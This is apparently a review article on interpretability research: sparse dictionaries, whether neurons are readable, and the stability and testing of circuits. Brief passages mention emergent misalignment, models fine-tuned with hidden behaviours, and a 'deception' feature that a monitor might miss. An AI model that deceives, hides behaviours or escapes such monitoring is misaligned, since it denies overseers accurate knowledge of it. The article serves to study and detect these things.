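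The hobbyist blamed the unnatural state that zero ablation creates. But the averages came from prompts that all contained a repeated pattern, so they may have preserved much of what the head contributes. The second result therefore weakens the attribution but does not refute it. The example covers only one model and one layer.

### Uses that survive

Dictionaries are still useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. Researchers have to choose a concept and label examples before they can train a probe, but they can find candidate concepts by looking through a dictionary's entries. In the indirect object circuit, dictionary entries led researchers to suspect that a signal records whether a name comes before or after "and", and they then confirmed this by changing the prompts. The strength of that test doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

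Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One dictionary entry, active on ungrammatical text, often did not match the dataset's labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. The same errors could later be found with an ordinary probe, so the dictionary was not essential. But on the mislabelled sentences, the entry was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe.

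Entries can also help to control or monitor a model if researchers judge them by their measured effects. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a case where labelled examples were scarce and ablating entries worked better than other methods to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns). *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses entries as targets during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses the number of active entries to study how models process prompts unlike their training data. These uses don't depend on a second training run producing the same dictionary.

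A dictionary is an unreliable inventory of what a model represents. When an entry labelled "deception" is inactive, the model may still be representing deception through a more specific entry that has absorbed it, or in a direction that this dictionary missed.

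## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. Some of the best-known examples came from InceptionV1, a 2014 Google model that recognises objects in photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described one neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It also described a circuit that appeared to spread a car detector over several dog neurons, and interpreted this spreading as superposition.

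In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had found the circuit with Chris Olah, withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata also argued, much more broadly, that researchers can study most networks neuron by neuron, without training a dictionary first. These claims need separate evidence, because the interpretation of the car circuit could be wrong even if superposition is common elsewhere, and neurons in language models could be readable regardless of what is true of InceptionV1.

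### A car spread over dog neurons

In layer 4c of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. It passed its signal to several neurons in the next layer that seemed to respond mainly to dogs, where Olah and colleagues had expected to find another pure car detector. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs, they inferred that mixing them again served a purpose, probably saving neurons. A later layer can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

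Suppose three neurons each respond with strength 1 to a different breed of dog, and a car activates all three with strength 0.6. A later neuron adds the three activations, subtracts 1.2 and sets any negative result to zero. A picture of one dog gives 1 − 1.2, which becomes 0, while a car gives 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. The later neuron therefore detects cars even though no neuron in the previous layer is a car detector. A picture with two breeds of dog would give 0.8 and cause a false alarm, so the scheme works only if the features rarely occur together.

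If this interpretation is right, some later neuron should recover the car from the combination, and disturbing the combination should stop it. If no later neuron recovers the car, the network isn't using the dog neurons to store a car, even though they respond to cars.

Olah and colleagues had checked for such later use in neurons that they argued detect curves. One of their seven arguments was that later neurons for circles and spirals use these neurons as expected. For the car, they showed that the signal enters the dog neurons, but not that a later neuron recovers it.

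### Why Cammarata withdrew the interpretation

Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination" and that the car signal was an ordinary case of generalisation. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example, so a single circuit had supported a general claim about how networks store features.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report on the essay by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes new tests in which Cammarata's team traced the circuit with gradients and ablations. The team concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. The neurons had seemed to respond mainly to dogs because the training set contains far more dogs than cars. On this account, these neurons send their signal to both the car circuit and the dog circuit.

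Later car neurons may therefore still use the "dog" neurons as evidence that something is facing the camera. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter could show the network a car and replace these neurons' activations with those from another symmetrical, front-facing object, such as a clock. If the neurons signal only that an object faces the camera, the network should still recognise the car. If they store the car as a combination, the later neuron that reads that combination should stop responding.

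Cammarata also reinterprets 4e:55, the neuron for cats and cars, as a detector of V shapes. According to 雷峰网, foxes' pointed faces and jets of flame activate it too, while round objects have the opposite effect. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had rejected the idea that the neuron responds to a subtle feature common to cats and cars. They relied on feature visualisation, in which a program alters an image to maximise the neuron's response. The resulting images showed whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts.

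Cammarata's team argues that the program added whiskers and fur because animals are so common in the training data. When they constrained the program to activate the network as real photographs do, the V shape appeared. But people can usually find some shape that a varied set of pictures has in common. Plain drawings would be a better test. If the neuron detects the V shape, a V with no fur or metal should activate it, and a round-faced cat should not. Olah and colleagues had tested their curve detectors this way, using artificial curves.

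### Cleaner networks and smaller ones

The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons responded to different kinds.

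These results count against the idea that a shortage of neurons forced the original network to mix unrelated things, since a network of the same size did not have to. They are weaker evidence about what the original neurons were doing, because they come from a different, retrained network. The percentage also depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as easy to interpret. Cammarata has put the network online, so others can check those judgements.

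雷峰网 also describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the 10 neurons. All 10 were still readable, but each covered more. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten earlier detectors for different angles.

However, this was an unlikely place to find superposition, because superposition needs features that are rarely active together and almost every photograph contains many curves. Curve detectors stored in superposition would constantly interfere with each other, so merging similar ones is the better solution under either theory. A fairer test would shrink a late layer that responds to objects, since each picture contains only a few of the many possible objects.

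### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its range to things related to what it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

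Under superposition, a network combines things in one neuron because they rarely occur together, so almost any unrelated pair can share one, whereas under recursive generalisation each new use of a neuron is related to an earlier one. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed its least readable neurons through training. These neurons seemed to expand into neighbouring concepts.

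Following neurons through training is important because a chain of associations is easy to invent afterwards. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that spreads from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli, but associations this loose could connect almost anything. A good control would test how often people can link concepts from different neurons just as well as concepts from the same neuron. Recursive generalisation also predicts that the intermediate uses appear first in training, which an experimenter could check without knowing the final ones.

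Even if the theory correctly explains a neuron's history, the neuron's current activation may still have more than one meaning. Researchers and later components of the network need information from other neurons to distinguish rapeseed from broccoli, because this neuron's activation alone could indicate either.

### An informal audit of language models

Cammarata calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis. The essay's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model. The audits treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

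The 90% figure is for poles, not whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would still have a different job at each. The figure also depends on how far the auditor looks into weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and considers the exact score unimportant compared with why things share a neuron.

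Earlier scores were far lower. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so the rise to 90% doesn't show how much more readable the networks have become. Some of the rise certainly comes from the tools. The Titanic neuron had seemed to have unrelated functions partly because an automated tool analysed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

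Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in networks being readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to give more weight to experiments with defined measures, especially those by other groups.

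### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons directly with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, using a test of subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model has to prefer "like" to "likes". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of prompts to rank neurons or features by their estimated effect on the logit difference, then evaluated the top-ranked ones on 40 more pairs. They used mean ablation to test each circuit's faithfulness and completeness.

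Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are because they used the output of a fully connected layer, after its second matrix had mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the coordinates of the mixed output lack.

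The size of the circuits also depended on how neurons were ranked. With integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's effect by changing its activation in steps, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features did. A newer method, RelP, closed the gap by replacing the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when calculating each neuron's effect. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The final tests used the original network, so they did not depend on RelP's approximations. Results for two Gemma 2 models were consistent with this.

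These experiments weaken one argument for dictionaries, that circuits made of neurons would be too large to study, but they don't show that each neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that handles plural subjects could also respond to chemistry, and a test that uses only sentences about athletes and managers would not reveal it. Arora and colleagues offer some evidence about meaning from a different task, in which the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons handled separate steps, such as finding the state, and changing them changed the model's answer.

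### Removing weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Cammarata is a co-author, and the others also work at Goodfire. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small fully connected networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

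Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss on text by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability. Most of what these neurons contribute to ordinary predictions therefore comes from their strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by circuit, based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had only one such group, or "mode", or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

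AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations and repaired 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
- Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

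The simulation is the most informative test because it measures whether the description preserves the neuron's effect on the model. The 95% figure is less impressive because few random passages mention Colorado, so a description that only names the right broad topic could score well. A harder test would use similar passages that don't activate the neuron, such as texts about Utah. Like feature visualisation, writing text to activate a neuron shows what the neuron responds to most strongly but can miss its other uses.

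### What neurons add to the output

In work that Anthropic published, Shone and Dunlap judge neurons mainly by what they contribute rather than by what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a simple output, as the "John" neuron does.

Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. Their outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Earlier studies had suggested that the network represents a concept differently from one layer to the next, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare.

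To read the outputs, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects what the model goes on to write, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and they built an improved version that mostly filters these positions out. The lens also gives its results as tokens, so a contribution that matches no particular word might not show up. The 1% figure could therefore be too low if neurons often add a second signal of this kind.

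Practical tests support the view that these readings are useful but imperfect. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they add, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

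The phrase "at once" also limits Shone and Dunlap's claim. A researcher who knows the current text can often tell which of a neuron's uses is relevant, but one who reads only the weights to learn everything the neuron might do still has to account for all of its uses.

### More neurons in larger models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) presents the main numerical objection. It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep active on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

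| Dense model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one prediction, even if each has a clear description. But the count doesn't measure how clear those descriptions are, so it doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. The count also covers everything the model computes at a token. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they asked a much narrower question: why the model preferred one verb form to another.

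Part of the increase may come from the 2.9% limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise. For example, a loss of 3 can rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2 can rise by only 0.058. Repeating the test with a fixed absolute limit would show how much this matters.

The same study also qualifies Goodfire's 92.2% figure. Tigges and colleagues removed neurons only from the experts the router chose, not from a shared expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. A better ranking, which compared all the neurons together, reduced this to 12%. The model can still do without most of its neurons on any given token, but not as many as the original figure implied.

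The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect could be smaller there.

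### Unusual text and combinations of neurons

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that Goodfire's results depend on the text used to obtain them. Safety researchers want to understand models mainly in unfamiliar situations, so the author proposes testing neurons on nonsense, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation should also predict more about the model's behaviour than someone could by just reading the prompt.

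An average over ordinary text could easily hide such failures. If removing weak activations tripled the loss on 1% of tokens and had no effect on the rest, the average loss would rise by only about 2%. That 1% might include the tokens that matter most in a safety investigation.

Other researchers think the essay is too optimistic. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much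 combinations of neurons matter.

A part that is easy to interpret on its own may do something unexpected in combination with others. In the networks that multiply permutations, each neuron only compares two cosets. Researchers had described those comparisons before they understood how the neurons work together to find the product.

### Superposition outside the neurons

Superposition could still be common in the residual stream even if it is rare among neurons. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream of 768 numbers. At most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the residual stream is where a network most needs compression. If neurons were also in superposition, the interference would create too much noise, and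 correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the superposition saved.

This would explain why neurons can seem easy to interpret while the connections between them are hard to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that exist only because different signals have to share the stream. Two parts can appear strongly connected because their directions overlap, even though they are never active on the same text. A researcher reading only the weights might mistake this for a circuit. Turner and colleagues still describe neurons as polysemantic in an article published two months before Cammarata's essay.

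At least in theory, neurons themselves can compute in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a layer that takes m yes-or-no features and computes, for every pair, whether both are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, but the number of neurons in the construction grows only as about m^(2/3), which is 100 here. The actual number would be larger because the formula omits constants and slowly growing factors. The construction tolerates small errors, but it doesn't show that training would produce such weights.

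Evidence from trained networks has been harder to interpret. In one toy model, 50 neurons appeared to use superposition to compute 100 separate functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's advantage to a connection that bypassed the neurons and mixed the inputs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. A later version of the toy model probably does compute in superposition, so the correction applies only to the original example.

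### Separate conclusions

The evidence from 2020 did not support the claim that InceptionV1 stores a car among its dog neurons, because it never showed a later neuron recovering the car. Cammarata's tracing suggests that the claim is false. That conclusion is more tentative, since it requires that no neuron in any later layer recovers the car, and a swap between front-facing objects would test it more directly. The V-shape explanation of the neuron for cats and cars is plausible but has less support.

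Three groups, only one of them at Goodfire, found that neurons form small circuits or have effects that people can usually describe. The belief that neurons are generally too tangled to study therefore no longer fits the evidence for current language models. The finding is best established for strong activations on ordinary text. The estimate that 90% of neurons have one main function is still informal, and inneratom-ai plans to test it by labelling neurons independently.

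Researchers can't infer that a network uses superposition just because a neuron responds to things that seem unrelated. The neuron may detect something they share, have learned to respond to one and then extended that response to the other, or add the same output for both. This evidence doesn't refute superposition in general, but to establish it in a particular network, researchers would have to find features that overlap and show that later components recover them separately.

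## What evidence is enough to reject an explanation

A result supports an explanation only if it would have been unlikely without the proposed mechanism. Interpretability researchers have sometimes discovered after publishing that their test gives the same result on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. Neuroscientists had a similar problem with brain scans, and some of their solutions also apply to neural networks.

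### False positives

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted emotional situations. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and a 5% false-alarm rate, for example, about 500 would come out positive by chance.

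*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods have a related weakness, and proposes running the whole analysis again on networks known to lack the mechanism. Suppose a probe scores T on the trained network. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

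If 4 of 100 copies reach T, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. If none do, it is about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 copies.

At every layer of the language model BERT, probes could predict whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because the comparison measures what training added. A word's starting vector already reveals much about its part of speech, and random layers preserve that.

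The experimenter also has to choose what to randomise. In a test of whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, the experimenters kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the end of the network, the trained layers explained clearly more than the random ones.

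Comparison with a random network is a useful minimum test, since even random transformers yielded readable dictionary entries. But a better result on the trained network shows only that training made a difference, not that it produced the proposed mechanism. Comparisons with shuffled labels, partly trained networks or networks with a single randomised block can rule out more specific alternatives.

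### How much circuits vary

A circuit also depends on the prompts and settings used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured this dependence in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) for EAP-IG, an automated method that uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the output. EAP-IG averages these estimates over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects. They applied it to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing a date range with a later year.

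Researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and used each to search for a circuit. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 connections would mean about 72 in common. It averaged 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The circuits from the redrawn datasets were the least stable, possibly because drawing with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, which reduces the variety of examples.

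Changing the settings could have a larger effect. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, changing how EAP-IG averaged its estimates and which replacement values it used took the circuit from 28 connections to 10, and the two versions shared only three. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

Neither circuit refutes the other. A connection can rank just above the cut-off with one set of prompts and just below it with another, even though its effect has hardly changed. The network may also have several routes to the same answer. Méloux and colleagues point out that more prompts or better estimates might remove some of the instability, but not all of it comes from estimation. When they calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect still typically varied between prompts by about half its average size.

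Some of the circuits were also poor explanations. On the indirect-object task, the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Differences between such circuits are weak evidence about how the model does the task.

The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Without a measurement like this, nobody can tell whether two circuits differ by more than the method's ordinary variation.

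### One mechanism or several

Even a reliable difference between circuits may not reflect a difference in computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences, predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They used five sets of tokens, four from different frequency bands in the training text and one mixed, and searched for a circuit three times for each model and set, which gave 75 circuits. Each band produced a distinctive circuit, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger.

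The differences had little to do with how the models copied. Connections found with only one band also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging activations between bands did not reveal different computations either. The researchers call this "phantom specialization".

A negative result like this needs evidence that the tests could have detected a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests on Pythia could still miss an advantage of one or two percentage points, or specialisation at particular text positions.

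The opposite mistake is to treat several mechanisms as one. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Faithfulness again runs from 0 for a fully ablated model to 1 for the full model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
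|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows indicate that the model handles the tasks differently, but the mixed circuit scores well on both. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from the two single-task circuits. Someone who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Overlap between the circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one way and 0.45 for neither. One-way transfer does not settle whether the variants use different mechanisms, since one variant may need only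 part of the other's mechanism. To avoid mixing mechanisms, the researchers group prompts by their estimated connection effects before searching for circuits, and treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

A circuit can also be important for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of attention heads and fully connected layers, then defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the prompts. When they used EAP-IG to make the selection, these common components made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's selection. Yet ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits had mostly the same fully connected layers.

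Circuits of individual neurons had the reverse problem. Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, but the common neurons made up only about 4% of those selected for each prompt. The results also varied with the search method. With RelP, the gap for heads and layers was 5.4 points. On average, RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task overlapped less (Jaccard index 0.23) than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

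An ablation that damages one task is weak evidence for a task-specific mechanism unless the experimenter has also tried it on other tasks. If it damages them all equally, that is evidence against a task-specific mechanism, although the ablated components may still be necessary for the original task.

### Explanations that fit equally well

More data cannot choose between two explanations that predict the same result for every experiment. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" defines the error of an explanation e as

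L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's predicted answer to q)

Each question is an experiment, such as ablating a head, and D measures the difference between two answers. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error.

A minimal example has an input X that is 0 or 1, two components A and B that each copy X, and an output that is 1 if A or B is 1. An experimenter tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. With only A or only B left, the output still equals X, so either circuit is perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because each has one component. Forcing a component to 1 when the input is 0 does distinguish them:

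| Experiment with X = 0 | Network | Predicted by A alone | Predicted by B alone | Predicted by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components predicts every result, so the new experiments reject both smaller circuits. Adding experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidate explanations. Even causal scrubbing tests only the swaps that a hypothesis allows.

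In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways that were consistent with their activations.

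The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, copying the activations for one step from a second input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as two incompatible explanations. In a network with duplicate parts, both could be true. The number of explanations grew with network size but fell when a network learned up to four tasks at once. Large language models learn many tasks, so the problem might be less severe in them, but nobody has shown this.

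### The limits of causal abstraction

Interchange interventions are the main test in causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers choose an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. They then swap a variable's coordinates between two inputs, translate the result back into activations, and let the network finish running. If the output always matches the algorithm's output after the same swap, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

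Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer has different activations for every input and that some setting of each layer can produce any output.

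The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm's variables. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for which name occurs twice. Since every prompt has its own activations, the map can identify the prompt from them, compute the repeated name and output it as a coordinate. After the exchange, it can output activations that lead the network to produce the algorithm's answer. The network only needs to have different activations for each prompt and be able to produce each answer.

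Their experiments also tested networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. A flexible learned map aligned Pythia models with an algorithm for the indirect object task at 100% accuracy, even when the models had random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers worked almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own improvement much more closely.

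One reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible map on names that were not used in training, it failed, as we would expect if it had memorised facts about the training names. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would generalise.

Another option is to allow only linear maps, as most studies have done. This avoids the theorem but assumes that the network represents the variables linearly. If it doesn't, a linear map can fail even when the algorithm is correct. Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason, much as in the subspace patching illusion. In an example from *Parasite Features* (2026), a map combines the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural with a neuron that has no effect.

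*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the result to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any program. Philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the object's parts to have the right causal relations. The theorem suggests that this requirement also needs limits on how the parts may be described. A perfect alignment is therefore convincing only if there are also good reasons to trust the map.

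### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: after the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's score should be unrelated to the intact model's score.
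- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers and two in transformers compiled from programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
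| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would therefore fail, while one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

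The circuits for indirect objects and later years failed, but they were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the later-years circuit made little difference to faithfulness. The failures are therefore good evidence that these circuits are neither exact nor minimal, but not good evidence that their main components were assigned the wrong roles.

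### When a failed prediction counts

An explanation predicts the result of an experiment only when combined with assumptions about the ablation, the score and the prompts. If the prediction fails, the explanation or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this problem for science in general.

Sometimes a misleading result clearly comes from the ablation method. When Shi and colleagues used replacement values from altered prompts, ablating the circuit for identifying indirect objects did more harm than ablating the whole model, and so did ablating the circuit for predicting later years. The pattern disappeared when they replaced the values with zeros instead, so the circuits themselves are very unlikely to explain it.

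Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head alone carries a name to the end of the prompt, but ablating it leaves accuracy at 99%. The logit difference may have fallen sharply even though accuracy stayed high, so the researcher should check it first. If it has hardly changed either, the researcher should repeat the ablation while holding later components at their normal outputs. If the model now fails, self-repair had hidden the head's role. The head is not indispensable, but the researcher may still be right about what it does.

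Suppose an explanation says that a particular attention head carries a name the model needs. If the model still succeeds when the head's output is replaced, the case against the explanation is stronger. The result should also hold with other replacement values and on new prompts of the kind the explanation covers, by a margin larger than the normal variation in scores between samples. The same procedure should detect such a head in a network known to have one, since otherwise the method may be unable to find it. If it passes these checks, the result counts against the claim that this head carries the name, but not against every explanation in which another head does.

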